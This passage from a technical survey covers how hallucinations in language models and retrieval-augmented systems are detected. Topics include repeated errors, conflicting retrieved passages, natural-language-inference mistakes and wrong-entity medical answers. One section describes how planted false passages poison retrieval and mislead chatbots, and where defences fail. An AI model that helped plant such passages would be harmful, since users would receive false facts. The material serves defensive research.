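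Darshan and colleagues face the same circularity and try to measure it. Disagreement among samples detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 and varying errors with 0.80 to 0.96, but they had used the same agreement to sort the errors into these two groups. They therefore built a detector that uses only one sample. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which fill in an answer over many steps, and the detector used the record of when each token settled and how confident the model was. Its AUROC on repeated errors was 0.60 to 0.79. Repeated errors were still harder to detect than varying ones in all six tests, although the difference was statistically significant in only four. Repeated errors therefore seem to be harder to detect even without the circularity, but by less than the first comparison suggests.

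The last row of the table uses a second model as a verifier. It processes the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its hidden states estimates whether the answer is wrong. The detector then takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores:

$$s = (1 - \lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

Different models tend to make different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

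A larger second model also helps. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states detected its self-consistent errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. But the larger Llama reached 0.874 alone, so most of that gain came from the stronger model rather than the combination.

### When every sample uses the same passage

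In retrieval-augmented generation, the samples usually share one set of retrieved passages, which could cause the same error in every sample where the errors would otherwise vary. Suppose the model has learned little about drug X, and its ten answers without documents split 6, 3 and 1. The search then returns a passage about drug Y, and the model wrongly applies it to X. All ten answers may then be 24%, and the semantic entropy falls from 0.898 to zero. Comparing the answers with a second model's may not reveal the error either if that model uses the same passage, because the two models' errors are no longer independent.

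Several measurements support parts of this argument. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) had three models answer each question 15 times with no passage, with a correct passage and with a passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to be misleading. The share of correct answers varied widely between questions when there was no passage, but was near zero for most questions when the passage was misleading. When a misleading passage turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, the models' token-level uncertainty stayed low.

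A misleading passage makes a model's wrong answers to the same question likely to match, though they can still differ. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models one altered passage among four that did not contain the answer, and told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. When they answered anyway, 63% of their answers repeated the false entity from the altered passage. The test took only one answer per question, so it shows a common source of error but not whether a model would repeat the same error across samples.

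The most direct evidence comes from Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*. One of their measures gives a rough count of the different meanings among ten answers. For Llama 2 on questions about obscure entities, it averaged 4.25 with no document, 2.28 with an irrelevant document and 1.17 with a relevant one. Even useless text made the answers more uniform. On questions that the model answered correctly alone but incorrectly after a keyword search, the measure fell from 2.59 to 1.45. The answers became more consistent as they became wrong. (The study counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so some of these "errors" may be right answers in other words.)

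Soudani and colleagues propose lowering the uncertainty score when the documents support the answer. A checker that does this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 on Natural Questions from 0.675 to 0.759. But the correction assumes that the documents are right. If a passage is false, the correction makes the repeated error look even safer.

Running a new search for each sample, perhaps with a reworded question, could restore some variation. This would help only if the searches returned different evidence, which is unlikely when the collection contains a prominent trial of drug Y but nothing about drug X.

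### Changing the question's keywords

A detector can also alter the question and see how the answer changes. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, use this method to find errors that a model makes even though it has learned the relevant facts. In their example, the model must say which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model picks him anyway, possibly because it links "Warner Bros. Records" more strongly to him than to Stewart.

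The paper describes this as a competition between two learned associations, or keys. Let $k_r$ be the key that leads to the right answer, $k_w$ the one that leads to the wrong answer, and $x$ the question. If the model knows the facts behind both keys, then under the paper's assumptions

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \propto \frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \cdot \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}$$

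Here $\pi(k)$ is how common a key was in training, and $P(x \mid k)$ is how strongly the question's wording goes with that key. A wrong key can score highest because it was common, because it fits the wording, or for both reasons.

An experiment on 91 errors supports this account. The researchers chose questions with one keyword that favoured the wrong answer and another that favoured the right one. Neutralising the misleading keyword raised the frequency of the right answer from 37.9% to 52.4%. Neutralising a random phrase of the same length left it almost unchanged, at 38.0%.

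The detector first neutralises each short phrase in turn and measures the change in the gap between the model's scores for its own answer and an alternative. It then deletes the most influential phrase and repeats the process on the remaining text. In one question, the model scored Peter Higgs 0.67 higher than the right answer, Stephen Hawking, on a log-probability scale. Without the phrase "received an honorary doctorate", it scored Hawking 0.33 higher. In another question, which the model had answered correctly, removing the most influential phrase shrank the answer's lead from 1.63 to 0.01 but did not reverse it. A classifier learns from labelled examples to tell such patterns apart.

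Tong and colleagues distinguish four types of error. The model may lack the fact, or it may have learned a wrong one. If a separate test shows that the model knows the fact, the error counts as distraction when at least five of six sampled answers are wrong, and as instability when two to four are. Tong and colleagues report AUROC for each set of questions, not for each type of error, so the table lists the scores for Llama 3.1 8B alongside the most common type of error in each set. SelfCheckGPT is a sampling method that scores how much other samples contradict an answer.

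| Questions | Commonest type of error | Keyword changes | Hidden-state probe | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, facts known to the model | Distraction (57%) | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.593 | 0.518 |
| Scientists, all questions | Missing fact (43%) | 0.794 | 0.646 | 0.580 | 0.528 |
| TriviaQA | Wrong fact (48%) | 0.949 | 0.873 | 0.747 | 0.708 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic problems | Distraction (47%) | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.790 | 0.503 |
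| DROP, reading comprehension | Distraction (57%) | 0.919 | 0.826 | 0.765 | 0.752 |

The first row fits the theory well. Most of these errors repeat, so sampling detects them little better than chance, while changing the keywords exposes them. But the type of error can't explain the whole table. Keyword changes worked best on TriviaQA, where distraction caused only 11% of the errors, and worst on GSM8K, where it caused 47%. The paper suggests that arithmetic mistakes depend on many steps rather than on one phrase.

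The TriviaQA score may be partly due to the test's design. The detector compares two candidate answers, and on TriviaQA and the scientist questions one of them is always right, a guarantee that a real system would not have. When the researchers removed the alternative answer, the AUROC in a matched test fell from 0.965 to 0.896 on TriviaQA and from 0.902 to 0.866 on the known scientists. Both results are still far better than those from sampling, though the sampling methods need no labelled examples.

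The 11% on TriviaQA is also relevant to retrieval. In these 56 of 500 errors, the model favoured the right answer without the retrieved text but was wrong in at least five of six samples with it.

Checking answers against reliable evidence can work better than any of these methods. When a fact-checking model received full profiles of the scientists and compared how well they supported each candidate answer, its AUROC was 0.926 on the known facts and 0.987 on all the scientist questions. When it checked only the answer the model had given, its AUROC fell to 0.717 and 0.809.

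## Comparing retrieved passages with one another, including planted ones

When every sampled answer uses the same passages, the samples can all repeat the same mistake. A detector can also check whether the passages disagree with each other before the model writes anything. This can expose a false or outdated page if the search also returned a better one.

### From five passages to one answer

The detector answers the question from each passage separately and groups the answers by meaning. Suppose the question is how much drug X lowers the risk of stroke, and the search returns five passages in this order:

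| Passage | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Report of a large trial | 24% |
| 2. News story about the same trial | "About a quarter" |
| 3. Review article that cites the trial | 24% |
| 4. Page on how the drug is made | None |
| 5. Report of an older, smaller trial | No effect |

Three passages support 24%, one supports no effect, and one doesn't address the question, so the passages give two conflicting answers. The system can report both answers with their sources, choose one, or abstain. To choose, it might count passages or judge which source is more credible. *ConflictRAG* chooses by credibility and adds notes on the conflict and a statement of confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) instead gives each passage to a separate language-model agent, and the agents debate and revise their answers. Counting passages would favour 24% here, but the first three passages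 all rest on one trial, so they are not independent evidence.

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, measure the conflict and use the result to decide what to do. A small language model gives each candidate answer an evidence score based on one passage at a time. If there are $M$ candidates and the passage's score for answer $j$ is $e_j$, the belief in that answer and the remaining ignorance are

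$$b_j = \frac{e_j}{M + \sum_i e_i}, \qquad u = \frac{M}{M + \sum_i e_i}$$

The beliefs and the ignorance add up to 1. The example has two candidate answers. Suppose each passage with an answer scores 8 for that answer and 0 for the other. Its belief in that answer is then 0.8 and its ignorance is 0.2. The page on how the drug is made scores 0 for both answers, so its ignorance is 1 and it has no effect on the result.

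The conflict between two passages is the belief they place in different answers:

$$K = \sum_{r \neq s} b_r\, b'_s$$

For the large trial and the older one, $K = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The system combines the passages one after another, and at each step the new uncertainty is

$$U = u\,u' + \lambda K$$

with $\lambda = 0.6$ by default. The answers share the remaining belief in proportion to their support outside the conflict. If the final uncertainty is below 0.35, the system answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65 it reports the conflict, and at 0.65 or more it abstains.

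After four passages, the uncertainty in the example is only 0.008. The fifth raises it to 0.478, so the system reports the conflict. But if the search ranks the older trial first, the same formulas give a final uncertainty of 0.076, and the system answers "24%" directly. A lone dissenting passage therefore has the most influence when it ranks last, which is hard to justify. The system also records the average conflict over all pairs of passages, which is 0.192 in either order, but does not use it for this decision.

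Hossain and colleagues tested the system on questions from the RAG benchmark CRAG that have unreliable or contradictory evidence. They compared it with ordinary RAG and with Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of the retrieved text.

| System | Responses with an unsupported or contradicted claim | Conflicts reported properly | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
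| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

Some of the improvement may come from answering less often. If the abstentions contained no bad claims, about 57% of EvidentialRAG's other responses contained one, compared with 60% for Corrective RAG. Hossain and colleagues reject this explanation because a separate factuality score also rose, from 38.5 to 47.1. When they tested higher thresholds, both abstentions and bad claims fell (to 28.4% and 32.1%), which supports their view.

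### How often real searches return conflicts

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) entered 1,510 unambiguous factual questions into Google and had annotators compare up to ten results for each. About 25% of the questions had results with different answers. These questions averaged 2.47 distinct answers, and at least half of the results supported one answer for only 29% of them, so a majority vote will often fail when results conflict.

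The annotators most often chose the answer with the most support. They also considered the source and their own common sense, but seldom the date. GPT-4o-mini matched the reference answer exactly on 42.5% of questions with conflicting results and 54.1% of the others. Telling it to use a majority vote, as the annotators most often did, lowered the first figure to 40.6%, and limiting the results to trusted sites didn't help either. Conflict may not explain the whole gap between the two groups of questions, because open-ended "how" questions produced conflicts most often and are probably harder even without conflict.

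The 25% figure may also include conflicts that exist only in the short Google snippets Liu and colleagues used. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, found that snippets often leave out the context needed to interpret an answer. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates were for different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car.

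### Real and apparent conflicts

Two passages conflict only if they give incompatible answers about the same thing at the same time and under the same conditions. In the stroke example, the older trial might have enrolled people who had never had a stroke, and the large trial only people who had. Both results could then be right, and a good answer would give both and name the two populations. Pages about two different people called Michael Jordan can also seem to conflict when they do not.

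Cattan and colleagues had experts sort 458 search questions by how their results related to each other. The experts separated compatible answers from opposing ones by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all of them.

| Relation between the results | Example | Best response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The Titanic sailed on "10 April 1912" or in "April 1912" | Answer directly | 161 |
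| Complementary | Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city | Combine the answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Whether fasting benefits people with diabetes | Summarise each side neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | 35, 37 or 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage | Prefer the latest figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | One page gives the wrong release date for a television series | Ignore the false page | 5 |

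The researchers chose questions likely to cause conflicts, so these numbers are not typical of all searches, but they show that a detector which treats every difference as an error would raise many false alarms.

Models still often confuse the categories. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and 11 cheaper classifiers on 406 of the questions. Gemini chose the right category for 70.0% and the classifiers for 50.0% to 67.0%. Removing the publication dates made no significant difference to any of them. They seem to recognise old pages by their content, such as the words "former" and "as of", so they may miss outdated pages without such clues.

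### Conflicts that require several facts

Conflicts made by entity substitution are too easy to detect, because a model can find them by matching two sentences. In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) built subtler conflicts from networks of linked facts in Wikidata. They had a language model change some facts in a network, removed poor results by hand, and used another model to turn the original and altered networks into text.

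In one example, the original fact is that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains the municipality of Novo Jardim. In the altered version, Tocantins borders Mato Grosso, and Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. Neither new fact alone contradicts the original. To see the contradiction, the reader has to combine them and also know that a municipality belongs to only one state.

Lee and colleagues gave five models 1,080 pairs of passages. On average, the models detected 64.5% of the conflicts but located all the conflicting statements in only 40.5% of the pairs. A system that can't locate the conflicting statements can warn the user about a conflict but can't explain it. The models did worse at both tasks when a conflict required several facts than when it involved only one. GPT-4o-mini did best overall, with 83.6% for detection and 55.0% for location.

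These scores measure only recall, because every pair contained a conflict. A model that always reported a conflict would get a perfect detection score. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably do better.

### Planted passages

A single false page planted for retrieval should stand out if the other passages contain the right answer. Khatri and colleagues tested this on 96 questions whose sources agreed, by rewriting one source to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered source sets as misinformation, compared with 3.1% of the originals. It labelled 28.1% of the altered sets as having no conflict. The model's memory may also contradict a lone false passage.

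Several matching planted passages can reverse the result of the comparison. Some defences answer from each passage separately and combine the answers, but *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) notes that one such defence fails once more than half of the retrieved passages are planted. EvidentialRAG treats all passages as equally reliable. With the scores in the stroke example, if the only passages retrieved were two matching false ones, their answer would have a belief of 0.96, and the system would answer directly.

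On an obscure subject, there may be nothing to contradict even a single false page. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the journalist describes publishing a page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Gizmodo later found that both had stopped. Google's answer mentioned a misinformation case, so by then it apparently had information that contradicted the original page.

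Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, found the same weakness with an invented disease called bixonimania. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, several popular chatbots presented it as a real condition. The OECD's incident record *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot among them. No genuine medical page would have discussed the disease, even to deny that it existed.

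### When the evidence is consistent but absurd

False evidence can mislead a model even on subjects it knows well. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) started with 203 questions comparing medical treatments, each with reports of the clinical trials that answer it. Its test, MedCounterFact, replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports with a nonsense word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models had to choose whether the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

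Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments, but with the reports they gave largely the same answers for both. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model's average rate of "uncertain" was less than 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes. For toxic substances, the reasoning in up to 80% of the responses gave no sign that the treatment was implausible. In one response, the model reinterpreted a SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material.

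A model has no memory of the substitute "blirbex", but the same is true of a new drug, so following the trials is reasonable. When the substitute is mustard gas, the trials should conflict with the model's memory, yet the conflict rarely affected the answer. Comparing the passages would not reveal either substitution, because the question and all the passages contain the same substitute.

The wording of the questions, which were about what the given studies show, may explain part of the result. A model can report a false trial faithfully without endorsing the treatment. A patient would still need a warning, which the models rarely gave. Mo and colleagues accept that the right boundary between faithfulness and safety is unclear.

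They also used the word "toaster" as a case study of how the evidence changed the internal state of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. A probe trained to separate treatments from objects classified "toaster" as a treatment after about six mentions in the altered trial reports. The same word in random sentences from other trials did not have this effect. The model's knowledge of toasters seems to have influenced it only briefly.

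Two possible remedies each slightly increased uncertainty in the two small models tested, but the models still tended to follow the evidence. In one, another model flagged implausible evidence before the main model answered. In the other, the main model first answered from memory and then saw that answer alongside the trials.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If no comparison catches a planted passage, an operator may still be able to find it after a user reports the wrong answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues built RAGOrigin to do this. In their tests, they planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Without defences, the RAG system gave the attacker's chosen answer to between 69% and 100% of the questions, depending on the attack and the collection.

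To narrow the search, RAGOrigin first ranks the collection by similarity to the question, then works down the ranking, generating an answer from each batch of five texts. It stops when half of the batches tested so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen texts to examine.

It then gives each text $u$ three scores. $ES$ is the text's similarity to the question, $SC$ is how well a language model can predict the question from the text, and $GC$ is how probable the wrong answer becomes when the model has only that text. The system puts the scores on a common scale, shown by the bars, and averages them:

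$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

Finally, a clustering algorithm divides the texts into two groups, and the system labels the group with the higher average as planted. Zhang, Xin and colleagues report high accuracy across 15 kinds of attack and seven datasets.

This method doesn't require passages to disagree, but someone must notice the error and report it honestly. The operator must also establish that planted text caused the error, because the clustering produces a suspect group whether or not it did. A report of a genuine trial of drug Y could score highly if it led the model to a wrong answer about drug X, since it resembles the question and makes the wrong answer more likely. Deleting that report would remove accurate evidence about Y.

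## The assumption that two texts are about the same thing

Many of the detectors described so far need a model to decide whether one text contradicts another. Two statements about particular things contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. For example, a report that drug Y lowers the risk of stroke by 24% doesn't contradict a claim that drug X lowers it by 31%. The standard training data for natural language inference (NLI) is mostly built on the assumption that the two texts are about the same thing. Models trained on it often label a text as contradicting a claim, and sometimes as supporting it, when the text is about something else.

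### One boat or two

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but if they describe different ones, both can be true and the right label is neutral. The label depends on whether the sentences refer to the same boat and event (coreference), and the sentences don't settle that.

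Support can depend on coreference too. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

For statements about particular things, the probability of a contradiction is

$$P(\text{contradiction}) = P(\text{same thing}) \times P(\text{incompatible} \mid \text{same thing})$$

A model that always assumes that two texts are about the same thing sets the first factor to 1, so its estimate of the probability of a contradiction equals the second factor. Suppose the figures 24% and 31% would be incompatible with probability 0.95 if they were for one drug, but there is only a 1% chance that X and Y are the same drug. The probability of a contradiction is then about 0.01, but the model's estimate is 0.95. General statements are an exception because they can contradict a report about a drug without naming it. For example, "No drug lowers the risk of stroke"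 contradicts the report about Y.

### How the assumption entered the training data

De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, counted two texts as contradictory if they involved the same event and were extremely unlikely to both be true. Short texts rarely prove that they describe the same event, so the researchers assumed that compatible noun phrases referred to the same thing unless there was clear evidence against it. In one example, a woman in one text stabs her partner because she doesn't want to watch Germany's final match, and a woman in the other passionately wants to watch the game. Nothing proves that they are the same woman, but a reader who saw the sentences together would probably think so.

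De Marneffe and colleagues' detector needed a filter to remove pairs of sentences about different events. Without one, a sentence that gives the diameter of Pluto's moon as about 25 miles would seem to contradict one that gives 5,100 km for Titan. On development data, the filter raised precision from 55.1% to 61.9% and lowered recall from 32.9% to 31.7%. It still let through reports of two separate attacks on Iraqi convoys. De Marneffe and colleagues suggest that a detector needs information about how common an event is. Convoy attacks were frequent, so reports that give different locations probably describe different attacks. But President Kennedy was assassinated only once, so reports that disagree on where it happened contradict each other.

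For their dataset, SNLI, Bowman and colleagues wanted one rule that would give every pair of sentences a single correct label, but both simple rules had problems. If annotators never assume that the two sentences refer to the same thing, they find contradictions only between sweeping statements. If they always assume it, a sentence reporting Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because the two can't describe the same event.

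The researchers avoided most of these problems by using photo captions. They showed each worker a caption without its photo and asked for three more captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. A worker who read about a dog lying in the grass could safely assume that the photo had only one prominent dog, and write a false caption about that dog. The task led workers to write about a single scene without needing a theory of coreference.

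SNLI contains 570,152 sentence pairs, and the researchers had four more annotators label about a tenth of them. All five labels matched for 58.3% of these pairs, and at least three matched for 98%. In one pair that all five annotators labeled "contradiction", one sentence describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd and the other describes a man driving down a lonely road. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same photo, since both could be true of different cars.

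In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) extended the method to ten kinds of text, including government documents and fiction. They worried that coreference would cause more disagreement without a concrete scene, and doubted that untrained annotators could follow explicit rules about it. After trial and error, they told annotators that each line of non-fiction described "a situation or event" and asked for sentences about it. Agreement on the new dataset, MultiNLI, was almost the same as on SNLI, and annotators were unanimous on 58.2% of the checked pairs.

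The shared assumption probably helped, because annotators didn't have to decide something they couldn't determine from the sentences alone. But neither study had annotators label the same pairs without the assumption, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), which sets out labelling rules for Hebrew sentence pairs, still uses this convention. Annotators treat both sentences as descriptions of the same situation, read a pronoun in the second as referring to an entity in the first, and choose "neutral" if several entities would fit. *PropSegmEnt* (2022) instead let annotators use the surrounding documents to judge whether two texts were about the same thing. They found few contradictions, and the paper suggests this may be partly because coreference was hard to establish.

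### The Mughal prime minister

Some pairs divide annotators even when the task encourages them to assume coreference. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses a MultiNLI premise about something Jahangir's wife, Nur Jahan, built for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister". The hypothesis is that her husband Jahangir served as Mughal prime minister.

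| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 5 annotators | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Later 100 annotators | 24 | 45 | 31 |

The sentences contradict each other if "Mughal Prime Minister" refers to the same person in both. If the father and the husband held the office at different times, both sentences can be true and the label is neutral. The votes for entailment are harder to defend and may come from the many words the sentences share.

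Jiang and de Marneffe identified coreference as a possible source of disagreement in 75 of 450 MultiNLI pairs. Only three of the original five annotators had agreed on a label for each of these 450 pairs, so the share is probably lower in MultiNLI as a whole. In 11 of the 75, at least 80 of the 100 later annotators still chose the same label. Annotators can therefore agree because they made the same assumption about coreference, even though the text left it open.

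### False contradiction and false support

In retrieval-augmented generation, nothing guarantees that the passage and the answer are about the same thing. Suppose the search returns a trial in which drug X lowered the risk of stroke by 31% and another in which drug Y lowered it by 24%. If the model correctly answers that X lowered the risk by 31%, a checker that assumes both texts are about the same drug may label the trial of Y a contradiction. If the model wrongly answers that X lowered it by 24%, the checker may count the trial of Y as support and miss that the figure belongs to a different drug. Many checkers keep the highest score from any passage, so one such mistake can decide the verdict on a claim.

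De Marneffe and colleagues expected the assumption that two texts are about the same thing to cause only false contradictions. They argued that any unsupported element in a claim rules out entailment, whether or not the texts describe the same event. By this reasoning, a passage that mentions only drug Y should not entail a claim about drug X. In practice, NLI models produce false entailments as well as false contradictions.

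*On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measures the two mistakes with a test called RefNLI. The researchers took claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, and used a keyword search to find ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. An NLI model based on RoBERTa then compared the claim with every sentence in those passages. The researchers excluded sentences from the correct Wikipedia page and sentences the model had labelled neutral. From the rest, they drew a random sample and labelled 1,143 claim-sentence pairs by hand.

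| Label | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The sentence can't support or contradict the claim, whatever its expressions refer to | 905 |
| Ambiguous | The two may or may not be about the same thing, and the verdict depends on which | 135 |
| Contradiction | They are probably about the same thing, and the claim is probably false | 66 |
| Entailment | They are probably about the same thing, and the sentence fully supports the claim | 37 |

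In one ambiguous pair, the claim is that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and the sentence says that "he" made his in 2009. They conflict only if "he" is Khan. In a neutral pair, the claim is about coal deposits in Wales and the sentence is about rare-earth elements in an unnamed place, which has no bearing on the coal even if that place is Wales. The RoBERTa model labelled both pairs as contradictions. Since it labelled all 1,143 pairs as either entailment or contradiction, at most 103 of its labels (9%) can be correct.

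Chen, Malaviya and colleagues then trained another model, T5-large, on five NLI datasets separately and in combination. They also tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra with eight worked examples in its prompt. The published precision and recall imply the counts below, which exclude the ambiguous pairs.

| Model and training data | Wrong among its contradiction verdicts | Wrong among its entailment verdicts | Neutral pairs recognised (of 905) | Real contradictions found (of 66) |
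|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, SNLI | 676 of 738 (92%) | 32 of 65 (49%) | 199 | 62 |
| T5, MultiNLI | 506 of 568 (89%) | 19 of 51 (37%) | 382 | 62 |
| T5, ANLI | 255 of 315 (81%) | 49 of 80 (61%) | 606 | 60 |
| T5, FEVER | 134 of 143 (94%) | 172 of 197 (87%) | 604 | 9 |
| T5, VitaminC | 225 of 280 (80%) | 76 of 107 (71%) | 610 | 55 |
| T5, all five | 326 of 387 (84%) | 95 of 128 (74%) | 488 | 61 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 67 of 106 (63%) | 23 of 53 (43%) | 819 | 39 |

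The SNLI model labelled about three quarters of the neutral pairs as contradictions and only about 3% as entailments. We would expect this if the model had learned to treat any two different scenes as conflicting accounts of one scene. The FEVER model made more false support errors than false contradiction errors, so which error is more common depends on the training data. ANLI, whose annotators probably relied least on the assumption, was the most useful dataset for detecting contradictions, though it differs from the others in many other ways.

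These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because the sample excludes every sentence that the RoBERTa model correctly labeled neutral. A T5 model with similar training probably shares many of RoBERTa's mistakes. The selection may also make Gemini look better, because it is a different kind of model. Even so, Gemini missed 27 of the 66 real contradictions. It dates from 2023, and newer models probably do better.

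Another experiment supports the idea that the training labels cause some of these errors. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues removed entailment and contradiction pairs whose sentences had few words in common, since those labels probably depended on assumed coreference, and rebalanced the rest. For the model trained on all five datasets, the share of contradiction verdicts that were correct rose from 15.8% to 20.3%, and the share of entailment verdicts that were correct rose from 25.8% to 32.3%. However, the model found fewer of the real contradictions (84.8%, down from 92.4%). This filter would probably do little for drugs X and Y, because sentences about two similar drugs can share almost every word except the name.

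Shared words also mislead newer checkers. *StepGap* (2026) examined 13 errors that its checker missed on multi-step questions. In 6 of them, the evidence was related to the question but at the wrong level of detail, such as a district when the question required a municipality, and the NLI model still classified it as support. One category of missed errors in *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of hallucination detectors, includes facts applied to the wrong entity.

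### What the checker is shown

Even a checker that handles coreference perfectly can miss a wrong-entity answer if it never compares the passage with the question. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) sets out influential guidelines for human raters who judge whether an answer is "attributable to identified sources". The rater first decides whether the answer is understandable, without seeing the source. The rater then sees the source and decides whether one could accurately put "according to the document" in front of the answer.

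Under the guidelines, raters should ignore how relevant the answer is to the question. In one example, a user asks what era the British Invasion in music happened in, and the system replies with a list of bands that led it. The document supports the list, so the answer counts as attributable even though it gives no era. This is a reasonable way to measure one quality at a time, and Rashkin and colleagues say that relevance and source quality need separate checks. But a system that uses only the attribution score doesn't check whether the evidence is about the right entity.

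Raters use the question to work out what the answer means. Suppose the question is about drug X, the passage is about drug Y, and the answer is "It lowered the risk of stroke by 24%". The rater should read "it" as drug X and reject the answer because the passage doesn't support that claim. Raters can also be strict about names. Three of five raters rejected an answer that said Ann Veneman had received an award, because the document used only "she" and "Veneman" and might have been about someone else.

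The gap appears when the answer makes sense on its own and doesn't name drug X. A rater, like a claim-level checker, may well accept an answer that mentions only "treatment". A rater may also accept "Drug Y lowered the risk of stroke by 24%", but an attentive user could at least notice the different name.

An automatic checker that receives only the passage and the claim can fail to flag even the answer with the pronoun. Under the usual NLI convention, "it" in the claim refers to something in the passage. The checker therefore treats "It lowered the risk of stroke by 24%" as a claim about drug Y and labels it fully supported, but the user asked about drug X and reads it as a claim about X.

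## Real evidence presented as evidence about the wrong entity

When a user asks about drug X and receives drug Y's results, the data and citation are real, and nothing in the answer looks wrong. Caruzzo and colleagues measured how often medical RAG systems give such wrong-entity answers and argue that they can pass every automated check in common use. Whether an answer passes depends on how the model words it and what the retrieved passage contains.

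### How often models make this error

The main experiment was a factorial benchmark, which tests combinations of independently varied conditions to separate the effect of each one. Under the hardest conditions, the 13 models gave wrong-entity answers at rates from 8% to 87%, so at least one model usually avoided the error despite the misleading passages.

Models with extra medical or biomedical training made the error at rates of up to 86.7%, probably the highest in the benchmark. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the error more common. The highest rate alone can't establish this, because the general model that received the extra training may already have had the same weakness.

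The HealthContradict results seem to suggest the opposite, since the medically trained Meditron3-8B was less likely than Llama-3.1-8B to adopt a false answer from a web page. Both findings could be right. Medical training may help a model reject an implausible claim, but a stroke result from a similar drug is plausible.

Across the 740 drug-disease pairs put to the deployed system, the rate of this error was 7.8% overall but 13.6% for recently approved drugs, as we'd expect if it occurs mostly when evidence is scarce. The rate in actual use could be higher or lower, depending on how often users ask about new drugs.

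### Removing the other drug's evidence

To find the cause, Caruzzo and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what changes. They took the entity-specific clinical evidence out of the retrieved documents. In the drug example, this would mean deleting the trial results for Y and leaving only general material, such as a description of the disease. Wrong-entity answers disappeared completely, and all the remaining failures were confabulations, which here seems to mean invented evidence. (Farquhar and colleagues use the word in a different sense.)

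Removing the passage about Y stops the misattribution almost by definition, since a model can't misattribute results that it doesn't have. It is more informative that the models still failed, because if the passage had been the only problem, they would have reported finding no evidence about X. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that the two failures have the same trigger but develop differently. The trigger is presumably a request for evidence that the documents don't contain.

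An invented figure is easier to detect than one borrowed from another drug. If the model invents a 31% reduction, a strict comparison with the retrieved text will flag it because no passage contains that figure. The same comparison can miss the error if the model borrows Y's 24%, which does appear in the text. An operator who adds documents about related drugs could therefore see the measured hallucination rate fall even though the answers are no more reliable.

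### Three wordings of the same error

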